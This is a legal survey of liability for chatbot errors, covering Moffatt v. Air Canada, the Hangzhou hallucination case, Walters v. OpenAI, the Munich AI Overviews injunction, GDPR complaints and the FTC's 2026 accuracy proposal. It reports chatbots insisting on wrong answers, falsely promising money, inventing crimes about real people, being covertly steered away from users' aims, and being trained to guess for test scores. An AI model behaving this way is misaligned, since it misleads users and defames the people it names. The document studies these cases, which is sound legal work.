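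In the Civil Resolution Tribunal's *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the tribunal member, Christopher Rivers, treated the claim as one for negligent misrepresentation. Moffatt had to prove that:

- Air Canada owed a duty of care
- the statement was untrue, inaccurate or misleading
- Air Canada made it negligently
- Moffatt reasonably relied on it
- the reliance caused a loss

The duty followed from the relationship between a business and its customer. Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. Rivers took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called it "a remarkable submission". The chatbot was part of Air Canada's website, and the airline was responsible for everything on it. The chatbot's link to another page of the site did not help the airline, because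 customers have no reason to check one part of a company's website against another. Air Canada also relied on its contract terms but did not produce them.

Rivers based the award on the difference between what Moffatt paid and what the bereavement fares would have cost. Interest and fees brought the total to C$812.02. (His own figures for the tickets and taxes actually produce a difference of C$670.88, so two slips in addition cost Moffatt C$20.)

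The decision contains little about carelessness. Barry Sookman, a Canadian technology lawyer, regrets that the tribunal did not explain what Air Canada had done wrong, and suggests that the airline could have described how it built and tested the chatbot. Without that evidence, Rivers in effect inferred negligence from the mistake. Sookman also notes a report that the chatbot did not use AI. If so, the wrong answer was probably not a hallucination, and the case is better authority on who is responsible for a chatbot's words than on how much care is required when using a language model. The tribunal's decisions also do not bind the courts. AHBL's *Recent Aviation Decisions from the British Columbia Civil Resolution Tribunal* describes it as a quasi-judicial online body for certain claims of up to C$5,000.

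### The Hangzhou court's three questions

A Chinese user had less success against a company that ran a chatbot on its own model. In the first half of 2025, he asked the chatbot about university admissions, and it gave him wrong information about a campus. When he corrected it, the chatbot insisted that its answer was right, told him he would receive 100,000 yuan if the answer was wrong, and suggested that he sue in the Hangzhou Internet Court. He sued there for 9,999 yuan.

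The court dismissed the claim and announced on December 29, 2025 that its judgment was final. The full judgment is not public, but lawyers at King & Wood Mallesons describe the court's reasoning in CTILS's *Chinese AI Service Provider Found Not Liable for Generating AI “Hallucinations”* (2026). The court considered three questions.

The court held that the chatbot's promise of 100,000 yuan did not bind the company. An AI system is not a legal person, so it cannot itself make a promise. The chatbot was also not the company's agent, representative or messenger, and nothing showed that the company had used it to convey an offer the company had decided to make. Nor could the user reasonably treat such a statement as a commitment, given how unpredictable these systems are.

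In *State Farm v. Bockhorst* (1972), which Sookman cites, a US federal appeals court held an insurer to a policy renewal that its computer had issued. The insurer had programmed the computer to handle renewals, whereas the Chinese company had never decided to offer compensation. An airline that authorises a language model to grant refunds would be closer to the insurer and might be bound by the model's promises, because it would have chosen to let the model promise refunds, even though it would not know which ones.

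The court required fault for liability, applying the general fault rule in article 1165 of China's Civil Code. It classified the chatbot as a service, partly because generative AI has no stable quality standard that an inspector could check. It also thought strict liability would burden developers too heavily and hold back innovation.

The court applied different standards of care to illegal content and ordinary mistakes. A company must review its system's output strictly for harmful and illegal content. Chinese rules also require effective measures to improve accuracy, but they do not require every answer to be right, and the court considered it technically impossible to check the answers to every possible question.

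The company also had to warn users prominently that answers came from AI and might be wrong, and to give a specific warning at the right moment if a question concerned someone's safety or property. Its technical safeguards had to be at least as good as the market average, and better for services such as healthcare, counselling or emotional companionship. The company had displayed warnings on the welcome page, in the user agreement and in the chat interface. It had also completed the required government filings and assessments, and produced evidence of several layers of safeguards. The court found no fault and emphasised that the user had suffered no actual harm.

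Other Chinese courts do not have to follow the judgment, and the court expected the standard of care to change with the technology. Liang, of the law firm Gowling WLG, advises AI companies to keep incident logs and dated versions of their warnings. Air Canada's failure to produce evidence supports this advice.

### Why Air Canada lost and the Chinese company won

The results differed because of what each company knew about the subject and how much reason users had to trust its answers, not because Air Canada was a deployer and the Chinese company was a developer running its own service. Air Canada's chatbot answered questions about fares that the airline set and knew better than anyone. It answered people deciding whether to buy a ticket, on the website where they would buy it, and customers have good reason to trust a company about its own rules. The Chinese company offered a general chatbot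 and had no special knowledge of the university.

If a general chatbot with prominent warnings had misstated Air Canada's refund rule, its developer would probably not be liable under the Hangzhou court's reasoning. Under the reasoning in *Moffatt*, the university would be responsible for any loss if a chatbot on its own admissions page had given the wrong campus.

The evidence also differed. Air Canada cited no warning and gave no account of its precautions, and its customer had lost money. The Chinese company proved that it had given warnings and taken precautions, and its user had lost nothing. A deployer with better records than Air Canada's might therefore win on negligence even though the chatbot's words count as the deployer's own. But it would have to explain why it could not make its chatbot state its refund policy correctly.

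### *Walters v. OpenAI*

An American defamation claimant must prove that the defendant communicated a false and damaging statement of fact about them to someone else, and that the defendant was at fault. Since *Gertz v. Robert Welch* (1974), the Constitution has required even private claimants to prove at least negligence when the subject is of public concern. Public figures must prove actual malice by clear and convincing evidence. Strict liability is therefore largely unavailable, and the claimant has to prove fault in the developer's conduct.

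In 2023 the journalist Frederick Riehl used ChatGPT to research a lawsuit involving the Second Amendment Foundation, a gun-rights group. ChatGPT summarised passages that Riehl pasted in. When he gave it a link to the complaint instead, it replied that it could not open the link. He tried again, and it generated an invented summary in which the foundation accused the radio host Mark Walters of embezzlement. Walters had nothing to do with the lawsuit.

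On May 19, 2025, Judge Tracie Cason of a Georgia trial court ruled for OpenAI without a trial. According to *AI One Year On* (Tedone, 2026), Walters's failure to prove actual malice was one of three reasons for the decision, each enough on its own to defeat the claim.

The judge first held that a reasonable reader in Riehl's position would not have taken the answer as fact. OpenAI warned users that ChatGPT could be wrong, and just before generating the supposed summary, ChatGPT had displayed a message that it could not read the document. Riehl also knew about the real lawsuit and ChatGPT's errors. He never published the summary, and Loeb & Loeb's *Walters v. OpenAI LLC* (2025) reports that he established within an hour and a half that it was untrue.

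The judge also found that OpenAI was not at fault. OpenAI presented expert evidence of its efforts to reduce errors and warn users, which Walters did not rebut, and he offered no evidence of what a more careful developer would have done. His lawyers argued that a careful company would not release a system that generates false accusations, but the judge said that accepting this argument would impose liability without fault. The judge also found no actual malice, because nobody at OpenAI could have known that this answer would probably be false.

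Finally, Walters conceded that the answer had caused him no actual loss, and the judge found no basis for presumed or punitive damages.

The *Walters* ruling does not bind other courts, and its facts were unusually favourable to OpenAI. In a different case, a landlord might ask a chatbot whether an applicant has a criminal record, believe the burglary conviction it invents, and choose another tenant. Even if the developer gave the same warnings as in *Walters*, the landlord would know nothing that contradicted the answer, and the applicant would have lost a home. As a private person, the applicant would also need to prove only negligence. The developer could still win if the applicant, like Walters, could not identify a precaution that the developer should have taken.

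### When the company already knows

Walters had not asked OpenAI for a correction before he sued, but the activist Robby Starbuck says he complained to Google for almost two years. Those complaints are the more credible part of his argument for actual malice. According to the Delaware Superior Court, which assumed his allegations were true, Starbuck posted on X in December 2023 that Google's chatbot Bard had falsely linked him to a white supremacist, and he tagged Google and its chief executive. A Google employee contacted him, but in February 2024 she wrote that she had tried to help without success and had resigned. He posted again that month. Google's legal department then received letters from him on July 31 and August 12, 2025. All 22 statements he is suing over came after those letters, and they include invented accusations of rape and a shooting.

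Google objected that Starbuck's posts concerned Bard, an older product, but Judge Meghan Adams noted that Google had combined Bard with its successor, Gemini. Google also complained that Starbuck had not said what his letters contained. Adams replied that the letters might have identified the same 22 statements, and that this possibility was enough at this stage.

Google's third objection, that Starbuck had written to lawyers rather than engineers, may matter more later in the case. When the defendant is an organisation, the claimant must prove that the people responsible for the publication acted with actual malice. Adams would not assume that Google's legal department had no responsibility for policing the chatbot's output. At trial, Starbuck will have to show who read the letters, what they understood, and whether they could have stopped the statements.

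That last point is difficult because a language model does not store one false sentence that an editor can delete. Google cannot learn from a letter about an invented assault conviction that its chatbot will later invent a shooting, but it can learn that the chatbot invents crimes about Starbuck and act on that. In 2024 users noticed that ChatGPT stopped mid-reply when asked to write certain names. One was Brian Hood, an Australian mayor who had threatened to sue OpenAI because ChatGPT falsely described him as a convicted criminal. Such a filter is crude and also affects everyone with the same name, but it shows that a developer can respond to a complaint about a person without predicting the next falsehood.

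In a similar dispute over complaints in Illinois, James Keene, a former FBI operative whose story became the television series *Black Bird*, alleges that Google's AI Overviews, the summaries above its search results, described him as serving a life sentence. One overview attributed this to Wikipedia, which Keene says contained no such statement. In September 2026, a federal judge allowed part of the suit to proceed. Bot Mutiny's *Keene Amends Defamation Suit Against Google* (2026) reports that his new complaint, filed on October 14, accuses Google of repeating the falsehood through late September, long after he objected. If he proves this, Google could not use the argument that succeeded in *Walters*, that nobody had any way of knowing about the falsehood.

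Anyone who complains should therefore use whatever channel the company provides to send the chatbot's exact words, the question that produced them, the date, the product's name and proof that the statement is false. Correcting the chatbot in the conversation, as the Hangzhou user tried to do, does not show that anyone at the company learned of the mistake.

### The Munich ruling on AI Overviews

In Germany, damages for a false statement normally require intent or negligence, but a claimant who only wants the statement to stop does not have to prove fault. A court can order whoever is responsible for the statement to stop making it. The case that two Munich publishers brought against Google was therefore mainly about whether the AI Overview was Google's own statement.

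The publishers found that searching for one of their names with the German word for "scam", which Google's autocomplete suggested, produced an overview beginning with "Yes". It stated that they were known for dubious practices and linked them to companies they had no connection to. One of its sources was a law firm's warning about a different business.

Google argued that it was only displaying other people's information. If so, it would be liable only after someone had alerted it to an obvious violation, as with ordinary search results. On May 28, 2026, LG München I (2026), the Regional Court of Munich, rejected the argument and granted an interim injunction. The judges gave several reasons for treating the overview as Google's own statement:

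- The overview answered the question in its own words, organised the material itself and added advice on what customers should do.
- It contained claims that none of the linked pages made.
- Only Google could influence how the system worked, and it could compare an overview with the sources behind it.
- The publishers would otherwise have had nobody to sue over the invented claims, since the owners of the linked pages had never made them.

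Germany's highest civil court ruled in 2013 that Google generally became responsible for harmful autocomplete suggestions only once it knew of them. The Munich judges thought an overview went further because it answers a question, while autocomplete only suggests one. In *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?*, Vetrugno (2026) considers this direct liability the unusual part of an otherwise ordinary case about a falsehood.

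The judges did not decide whether Google had to check an overview before anyone complained, because the publishers had complained. The publishers wrote to Google on February 2, 2026, and Google replied that it could not process complaints sent to that email address. They then used its online form, but a similar overview still appeared on February 10. Google later argued that the text had changed, but the judges found that the system might generate the earlier text again and that Google had not given a binding promise to prevent this. Each breach of the injunction can cost Google up to €250,000.

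The publishers won only part of their case. The court refused to ban the statement that they worked with a particular debt collector, because they had not shown it was false. German law requires a defendant to prove a seriously damaging statement true, but the judges did not think this one was damaging enough.

The ruling is preliminary, and *Google to challenge German ruling* (Foo, 2026) reported on June 12 that Google would appeal. A regional court's decision does not bind other German courts. Grünecker's *AI Search Engines Before German Courts* (2026) notes that the Regional Court of Berlin II ruled in a related case days later, so the two decisions are best read together.

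The Munich reasoning is most persuasive when the system creates a falsehood out of accurate sources. UTS (2026) gives an Australian example. A newspaper credited a Sydney designer with illustrating its story about a historical child murder, and Google's AI summary then named the designer as the alleged murderer. The newspaper had published nothing false about the designer, so no one other than Google could be the author of the accusation. The argument is weaker for an overview that accurately repeats a lie from a website, because the injured person can sue the website's owner.

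### *Wolf River* and proof of loss

Wolf River Electric, a Minnesota solar contractor, claims the kind of financial loss that was missing in *Walters*. PPC Land's *Minnesota solar company sues Google over false AI-generated claims* describes how Wolf River's sales staff noticed cancelled contracts in late 2024. Former customers reportedly said they had backed out after reading in Google search results that the company had settled a lawsuit with the state attorney general over deceptive sales practices. No government had ever sued the company. Wolf River sued Google in March 2025 and put its losses for 2024 at $24.7 million.

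Customers could testify that they believed the answer and acted on it. The company must still prove that the false statement caused each cancellation, since customers also cancel contracts over price or financing. The parties will probably also dispute the fault standard. A contractor that is not a public figure would need to prove only negligence.

The rulings reported so far concern procedure. Google tried to move Wolf River's case to federal court, but Judge Jeffrey Bryan sent it back to state court in January 2026, as The Volokh Conspiracy (2026) reported. Wolf River had served its complaint with a letter stating its losses, so Google had notice that the case was large enough for federal court, but it missed the deadline for moving it.

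### How far these decisions can guide other courts

None of these decisions settles the law even in its own country.

| Case | Result | Limits as a precedent |
|---|---|---|
| *Moffatt* (Canada, 2024) | Deployer liable | Small-claims tribunal; thin evidence; chatbot reportedly not AI |
| Hangzhou (China, 2025) | Company not liable | First-instance court; full text not public; no actual harm |
| *Walters* (Georgia, 2025) | Developer not liable | Trial court; the only known reader did not believe the answer |
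| *Starbuck* (Delaware, 2026) | Case continues | Allegations assumed true; no finding of defamation |
| *Keene* (Illinois, 2026) | Part of the case continues | Early ruling; allegations unproven |
| Munich (Germany, 2026) | Google must stop | Interim injunction; Google announced an appeal |
| *Wolf River* (Minnesota, 2026) | Returned to state court | Procedural ruling only |

In *Starbuck*, Adams did not decide whether an AI system's output can be defamatory, because Google accepted that it can, for the purposes of its motion only. American courts may also have to decide whether the federal immunity for online platforms covers AI answers. As of October 2025, no American court had awarded damages for defamation by a chatbot, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited by PPC Land.

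### What an on-screen warning can do

Warnings helped OpenAI and the Chinese company, but neither won because of a warning alone. In OpenAI's case, the person who read the answer was experienced, and OpenAI had evidence of care that was not rebutted. The Chinese company had to prove its technical safeguards. In *Starbuck*, Adams would not yet consider Google's warnings because nothing in the record showed their content or which users had seen them.

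The Munich judges were more sceptical, finding nothing in the overview's text that suggested it might be unreliable. Google argued that users know not to trust AI blindly and can check the links. The judges answered that a speaker remains responsible for a false statement even if the audience could have discovered the truth, just as a magazine is responsible for a false cover headline even if the article inside corrects it. They added that an overview would be much less useful if people had to check every link.

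A warning that a chatbot's answers may be wrong has a different role in each kind of claim. In a negligent misstatement case, the person who saw the warning is the one who lost money, so it is fair to ask whether they should have trusted the answer. The disclaimer in Hedley Byrne v Heller worked because it came with the one statement that mattered and was addressed to a business that could look for better information. A permanent line under a chat box is much less specific. In a defamation case, the injured person may never have seen the warning and did not agree to it, as a customer might agree to a disclaimer in a contract, so it can help the company only by changing what readers believe. If most landlords ignore the warning, it does not protect a rental applicant whom the chatbot falsely calls a burglar.

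Courts should therefore ask for evidence of how readers respond to a warning, which a company can get by testing the warning on users. They should also consider what else the company tells users. Placing an AI answer above every other search result encourages people to read it first, and many will read nothing else. And once a company knows that its system keeps accusing a particular person of a crime, a general notice that AI can make mistakes should not excuse the company for letting the accusation continue.

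## Whether the law may require accurate answers as such

Advertising, malpractice and defamation law all require something besides a falsehood, such as a sale, a professional relationship or a damaged reputation. Many wrong answers involve none of these. For example, a student might ask a free chatbot when a treaty was signed and repeat the wrong year in an essay, without buying anything or suffering a loss that a court could measure. The law would cover that answer only if a legislature required accuracy for its own sake. A few laws already come close to doing this for particular kinds of information.

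### Credit reports, personal data and high-risk systems

The Fair Credit Reporting Act of 1970 governs American companies that compile reports on people for lenders, employers, insurers and landlords. A company preparing such a report must "follow reasonable procedures to assure maximum possible accuracy". The person described can sue even if they never dealt with the company, but must show that its procedures were unreasonable and that the report was wrong. A negligent company pays for the actual harm, while one that broke the Act knowingly or recklessly can owe up to $1,000 per person without proof of loss, plus punitive damages. The company must also investigate disputed entries, usually within 30 days, and delete those it can't verify.

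In *TransUnion v. Ramirez* (2021), the credit bureau TransUnion had flagged people as possible matches for names on a government list of terrorists and drug traffickers after comparing only first and last names. A jury found its procedures unreasonable. The Supreme Court nevertheless rejected the accuracy claims of 6,332 of the 8,185 people in the case, because TransUnion had not sent their reports to any business, so the errors had done them no concrete harm. Congress can therefore create a duty of accuracy, but private people can enforce it in federal court only if they have suffered such harm. If the duty covered harmless wrong answers, its enforcement would depend mainly on a public agency.

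The Fair Credit Reporting Act applies to a company that sells AI-written background checks on tenants. It probably doesn't apply to the developer of a general chatbot, who does not assemble information for that purpose, even if a landlord uses the chatbot that way. Marketing the chatbot for such uses could change this. In 2012 the people-search site Spokeo paid $800,000 to settle FTC charges that it had sold profiles to employers without following the Act. Spokeo had added a term forbidding such use, but according to the FTC the company did not stop existing customers from continuing it.

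European data protection law covers far more information. Under Article 5(1)(d) of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), personal data must be accurate, and companies must take every reasonable step to correct or erase inaccurate data without delay. People can also demand that companies correct errors about them. Regulators can fine a company up to €20 million or 4 percent of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

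The Austrian privacy group noyb has filed two complaints against OpenAI under these rules. The first, in April 2024, concerned a public figure whose date of birth ChatGPT got wrong. OpenAI said it could not correct the date, according to noyb's *AI hallucinations*. In March 2025, noyb complained to Norway's regulator on behalf of Arve Hjalmar Holmen. ChatGPT had combined real details of his life with an invented story that he had murdered two of his children, tried to murder the third and received a 21-year sentence.

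Ireland's Data Protection Commission (DPC) had taken over the Norwegian case by June 2025, and noyb still listed it as pending some 20 months after filing. ChatGPT had stopped repeating the story before any regulator ruled. Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *OpenAI faces GDPR complaint over ChatGPT's defamatory AI hallucinations* reports that noyb attributed the change to ChatGPT's new ability to search the web for information about people. Complaints can also end without a ruling, as when the DPC (2026) treated a separate dispute about access to data as settled after an AI company provided the data and promised to filter the person's verified details out of future training.

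Italy's data protection authority cited inaccurate personal data among its reasons for blocking ChatGPT for about a month in 2023. It lifted the block after OpenAI made several changes, including letting people ask the company to erase false information about them. OpenAI said that correcting the information was not yet technically possible. In 2024 a task force of European regulators concluded that warning users about errors is helpful but does not satisfy the accuracy principle by itself.

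OpenAI's best defence is that accuracy under the GDPR depends on the purpose of the data, and that ChatGPT's purpose is to generate probable text, not to keep a register of facts. This defence is hard to maintain for a product that people use to look each other up, particularly when it searches the web to answer them. But even a win for noyb would leave many errors uncovered, because the GDPR applies only to information about living people. A chatbot can misstate a drug dose or a company's legal record without breaching it.

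Article 15 of the EU's AI Act deals with the quality of the system as a whole. High-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants or assess creditworthiness, must achieve "an appropriate level of accuracy" and perform consistently throughout their lifecycle. The developer must state in the instructions for use how accurate the system is and how this was measured. The Act sets no minimum score, and a general chatbot is not normally high-risk. The rules for high-risk systems were due to apply from August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them, so counsel should check the current date.

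These laws mostly regulate procedures. A credit bureau with sound procedures is not liable for a mistake it could not reasonably have avoided, and a hiring system can comply with Article 15 of the EU AI Act while misjudging some applicants. The GDPR comes closest to requiring a true result because it lets a person demand that a company correct a particular error, which is the hardest of these requirements to meet with a language model.

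### A duty to reduce "careless speech"

Wachter and colleagues (2024) propose a much broader duty. They use the term "careless speech" for answers that sound plausible and confident but contain factual errors, misleading references or biased information. Unlike disinformation, careless speech involves no intent to deceive. A single answer need not hurt anyone, but they fear cumulative harm. If millions of pupils receive the same slightly wrong account of a war, and some later repeat it in print, the error spreads and other accounts become harder to find. Wachter and colleagues expect this to degrade science, education and the stock of facts that citizens of a democracy share.

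Wachter and colleagues examined European human rights law, the AI Act, the rules for online platforms and product liability, and found only limited duties of truth in particular sectors. They model their proposed duty on those of institutions that people rely on for knowledge, such as universities, schools, archives and libraries. It would require providers of both specialised and general language models to reduce careless speech and bring their models closer to the truth. They want providers to do this through open, democratic processes because they think companies should not decide alone what counts as true.

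The argument resembles the one for pollution limits. A factory's smoke may harm each neighbour too little for any of them to sue, but the total harm can justify a rule. The evidence of harm is stronger for smoke, however. Long-term damage to public knowledge is still a prediction, and chatbots also correct mistakes that people pick up elsewhere.

A regulator would also need to be able to check compliance. It could sample answers and see whether the sources they cite exist and support them. But to decide whether an account of a war's causes was careless, it would often have to take sides between historians. The proposal is therefore most workable as a duty to follow good procedures and reduce errors that anyone can verify, much like a credit bureau's duty.

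### The FTC's proposal of July 2026

The FTC has tried to derive a general expectation of accuracy from advertising law instead of asking Congress for a new duty. It voted 2 to 0 to seek comments on a proposed policy statement, which it released on July 1, 2026 (FTC, 2026). The proposal, *Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (FTC, 2026), appeared in the Federal Register on July 7.

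The FTC argues that AI companies have told consumers, expressly and by implication, that their systems aim to give the best answer that technology and resources allow. It bases this on the companies' marketing, and cites data suggesting that more than 90 percent of the time, users accept AI answers without checking them. It argues that users therefore reasonably expect a system to pursue the objectives they give it. If a company secretly steers the system towards a different objective, users may pay for a product that does not work as advertised and rely on answers that are worse by design. The FTC concludes that such steering is likely to be deceptive. Its main example is a company that secretly trains a model to distort factual answers in order to correct what the company regards as historical injustices.

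Spencer Fane's *FTC Proposes New Policy on AI Accuracy* (2026) explains that, under the proposal, a wrong answer caused by real technical limits does not by itself violate section 5, but overstating how rarely a system makes mistakes still could. A developer would not violate section 5 just because its chatbot named Sydney as the capital of Australia. It might if it advertised that the chatbot errs once in 10,000 answers when the true rate is one in 50. The FTC could challenge that advertisement without a new policy, since it used the same theory against Workado.

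The FTC also accepts that a system may balance accuracy against brevity and clarity, and that users sometimes want fiction. It does not object when companies block illegal content or refuse to help with cyberattacks.

A company could lawfully steer its answers towards other aims if it told users. A sentence in the terms of service would not be enough, and neither would a single notice that later marketing obscured. The further the system departed from what users expect, the more prominent and persistent the disclosure would have to be. The FTC offers no model wording. Arnold & Porter's *FTC’s Proposed Policy Statement on AI Accuracy* (2026) points out that a company cannot tell whether stating that its answers are designed to comply with anti-discrimination law would be enough. The law firm adds that a business that retrains a leading model for its own customers could also face enforcement,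 even if it has little control over the underlying model.

The proposal grew out of two executive orders by President Trump. Executive Order 14319 of July 2025 barred federal agencies from buying AI models that "sacrifice truthfulness and accuracy to ideological agendas", and listed critical race theory and systemic racism among the ideas it opposed. Executive Order 14365 of December 2025 extended the same idea beyond government purchases to the private market by directing the FTC to explain how section 5 overrides state laws that require companies to alter truthful answers.

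The order singled out Colorado's AI Act of 2024, which required companies to guard against disparate impact, meaning outcomes that disadvantage a protected group, whether intended or not. Colorado repealed and replaced the act in May 2026. Tech Policy Press' *The FTC Statement on AI Bias Lacks Conviction* reports that the new version uses existing civil rights laws as its standard. It also reports that when the FTC missed its March deadline, some observers assumed it had dropped the idea. The FTC instead argues that the new law still exposes developers to liability for discrimination by their customers, and that this may push developers to alter their systems' answers. It also argues that obeying a state law is no defence to deception, and that section 5 overrides any state law that requires a company to deceive consumers.

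The FTC had not adopted the statement by early December 2026, four months after comments closed. Adoption would change less than the dispute over it suggests, because the FTC would still have to bring a case and prove that a company had deceived consumers before penalising it. BCLP's *CTRL + ALT + DECEIVE* (2026) describes a policy statement as the agency's least binding tool.

### Objections, and how the FTC could answer them

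Twenty-one attorneys general, from 20 states and the District of Columbia, urged the FTC not to adopt the proposal. The Massachusetts Attorney General (2026), who submitted their comments, argues that AI systems have no neutral state for a company to depart from. Developers shape the answers at every stage, and the training text has its own biases. Correcting for a bias can therefore make a system more accurate. For example, a hiring tool that rejects qualified applicants because they are old is both discriminatory and wrong about who is qualified.

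The FTC could reply that deception requires only a difference between the aim a company professes and the aim it pursues, not a neutral starting point. Suppose a company promises that its travel chatbot will find the best hotel for each guest, but the chatbot ranks hotels by the commission they pay. The FTC can prove that the promise is false without knowing which hotel is best. This reply is good where the company has made a definite promise. Sayyed would therefore confine the policy to matters that someone can verify, such as whether a system consulted the sources it was supposed to. There is no single best answer to measure against when a system gives advice about a marriage or makes a disputed historical judgment.

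It is less clear that companies have made the promise the FTC attributes to them. Sayyed notes that people who do not check an answer evidently rely on it, but this does not show what they believe about how the company trained the system. Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and the Electronic Frontier Foundation, an online civil liberties group, add in *Comments of Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future* (2026) that the FTC's own examples contain different promises. xAI marketed Grok as "truth-seeking", while Anthropic described Claude as trained to be safe, accurate and secure, so a buyer of Claude has some reason to expect a compromise between those aims. The FTC could settle the question by surveying users, since it asks at least as much of advertisers.

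Another complaint is that the FTC applies its principle to only some hidden aims. It would treat an undisclosed commitment to "equity" as deceptive but not an undisclosed refusal on safety grounds, although both keep users from getting what they asked for. The FTC could defend the distinction if users expect a chatbot to refuse to help with a cyberattack but do not expect it to adjust historical facts. That may well be true, but the agency has presented no evidence of it.

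Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and EFF ask readers to imagine the same policy applied to newspapers. An agency would declare that newspapers had promised to report the truth, and would require any paper with an undisclosed ideology to change its editing or print a prominent disclaimer. They also warn that a later FTC could use the theory against a model's answers on climate or vaccines. Opponents of heavy regulation share some of this concern. The R Street Institute's *R Street Comment on FTC "Policy Statement Addressing AI Accuracy"* (2026) agrees with the agency that a patchwork of state AI laws is harmful, but opposes what it calls "algorithmic speech policing". The Cato Institute compares the proposal with the FTC's February 2026 warning to Apple News, which suggested that the way Apple chose stories might deceive users.

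Arnold & Porter expects the FTC to respond that it is pursuing misleading commercial statements, which the Constitution does not protect, rather than editorial judgment. The hotel example shows that this response can be right. It is much weaker when the only statement is a slogan and the agency has to examine the politics of the answers to show that the slogan was misleading.

The claim to override state law is the weakest part of the proposal. EPIC's *Comments of the Electronic Privacy Information Center* (2026) objects that only Congress can displace these laws, and that Congress's attempts to pause state regulation of AI have failed. Sayyed shows that state and federal law usually don't conflict, because a company can adjust its system as Colorado requires and tell users it has done so. That disclosure would prevent deception under the FTC's own reasoning. Arnold & Porter suggests a possible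 reply, that state laws obstruct section 5 by pushing developers into changes too complicated to disclose fully. But the FTC would need to identify such a change, and the difficulty of explaining a product has never made it impossible to obey both state and federal law.

The exemption for hallucinations raises the opposite problem. The attorneys general caution that hallucinations may become avoidable as the technology improves, and would then result from the developer's design choices, but to some extent they already do. A developer that trains its model to guess, in order to score well on the kind of test that Kalai and colleagues criticise, is pursuing an aim that users did not ask for and would not expect. If the FTC applied its principle consistently, the developer would have to disclose that aim.

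### Why American law protects some false statements

Congress could pass a clear statute in place of the FTC's theory, but the statute would still have to satisfy the First Amendment. In 2007 Xavier Alvarez, a member of a California water board, falsely said at a public meeting that he had received the Medal of Honor, which was a federal crime. In *United States v. Alvarez* (2012), the Supreme Court struck down the law by six votes to three. Four justices rejected the government's argument that false statements have no constitutional protection, because they feared that accepting it would let the government list subjects on which falsehood is punishable. Two others applied a less demanding test but found that the law reached too many harmless lies.

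The four justices in the *Alvarez* plurality distinguished fraud, defamation and perjury, where a false statement is tied to some specific harm. *Alvarez* therefore poses little danger to the law of fraud or negligent misstatement, and none to a warranty, because the seller chose to make the promise. It is a serious threat to a general duty to give accurate answers or to reduce careless speech, because the purpose of either duty would be to cover falsehoods that injure nobody in particular.

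A legislature could improve a law's chances of surviving a First Amendment challenge by regulating the developer's procedures instead of punishing individual answers. The subject of the answers also matters. In *Dun & Bradstreet v. Greenmoss Builders* (1985), a credit report sent to five subscribers wrongly stated that a construction company was bankrupt. The Supreme Court upheld damages without proof of actual malice because the report did not involve a matter of public concern. A duty of care over what chatbots tell landlords about applicants is therefore much more likely to survive a challenge than one over what they tell voters about history.

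Developers must also show that a chatbot's answers are protected speech. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court held that social media companies engage in expression when they select and arrange posts. Justice Barrett, in a separate opinion, left open whether the same is true when a company hands those decisions to AI. In *Garcia*, the case against Character.AI, Judge Conway was not prepared to hold at that early stage that the chatbot's output was speech. Courts will probably give chatbot output some protection eventually, because users have their own right to receive information, whether or not a person wrote it.

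### Advertisements and compulsory disclosure

Commercial speech, which mainly proposes a sale, has weaker protection, and misleading commercial speech has none under *Central Hudson v. Public Service Commission* (1980). The FTC's substantiation rule and its case against Workado are therefore secure, as is a duty not to overstate an accuracy rate.

Most answers are not commercial speech, even when the user pays for them. Selling a history book does not make its contents commercial speech, and the same is true of a subscriber's conversation about Roman history. An airline chatbot's fare quote is different because it is part of a sale. The First Amendment would probably offer little protection to a deployer whose chatbot misdescribes the deployer's goods. A developer has a much stronger First Amendment argument against a regulator that wants to correct its model's answers on public affairs.

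The government can also require advertisers to disclose "purely factual and uncontroversial" information, under *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985). This is the most promising legal basis for a duty to publish accuracy figures. A developer would have a good objection if it had to describe its own values as a departure from accuracy, which is roughly what the FTC's proposal would require. In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), the Ninth Circuit blocked parts of a California law that required social media companies to report how they define categories such as hate speech, because the reports would reveal the companies' opinions on contested subjects.

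Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and EFF suggest more defensible disclosures. A law could require companies to summarize technical facts in a standard format, similar to a nutrition label, or to publish the written instructions they give their models before each conversation. Those instructions already exist, so companies would not have to profess any belief, and 89 percent of participants in a 2026 study supported some openness about them. The three groups are more cautious about compulsory test scores, because many current tests do not reliably measure what they are supposed to. For now, they would use such tests as evidence for developers' voluntary claims. A legislature that wants to go further should name the test and require only the result.

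### Professional advice after *Chiles v. Salazar*

Some lower courts used to give professionals' speech less protection than other people's. In *NIFLA v. Becerra* (2018), which concerned a California law requiring certain pregnancy clinics to provide notices about state-funded abortion, the Supreme Court refused to recognise professional speech as a separate category. The Court said states can still regulate professional conduct when this affects speech only incidentally, and gave malpractice suits as an example.

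*Chiles v. Salazar*, decided on March 31, 2026, restricts states further. Kaley Chiles, a licensed counsellor who uses only talk therapy, challenged Colorado's ban on conversion therapy for minors, meaning treatment intended to change their sexual orientation or gender identity. The Court agreed with her, 8–1. Syracuse Law Review's *The First Amendment in Therapy* explains that the state discriminated between viewpoints because it let counsellors affirm a client's identity but not help the client change it. The Court rejected the argument that Colorado was regulating only conduct. It sent the case back for the lower courts to apply strict scrutiny, under which a law survives only if it is narrowly designed to serve a compelling interest. According to SCOTUSblog, the Court strongly hinted that the ban would fail.

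A malpractice claim over AI advice should survive these rulings, because the claimant must prove injury and incompetence, and the court does not penalise the adviser for holding a view. Laws that bar chatbots from whole subjects are more vulnerable. Illinois's ban on AI therapy and New York's bill on chatbot advice both depend on what the chatbot talks about. Their defenders can point out that neither favours one viewpoint and that both concern who may practise a profession, so *Chiles* does not settle whether they are valid. A law that required chatbots to give the state's preferred answer to a disputed medical question would be very hard to defend.

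### Whether Section 230 covers text that a model composes

Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act (1996) can bar a claim before a court considers a free speech defense. It provides that nobody may treat an online service as the publisher or speaker of information that someone else supplied. If a user of a review site falsely accuses a plumber of theft, the plumber can sue the user but usually not the site. The immunity does not cover information that the service helped to create.

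A developer would argue that its model only rearranges what other people wrote, at a user's request. Courts have accepted similar arguments for search engines. In *O'Kroley v. Fastcase* (2016), a Google search result ran two unrelated court cases together, so that a man appeared to be involved in a case of indecency with a child. A federal appeals court held Google immune because it had displayed text from another website without adding to it.

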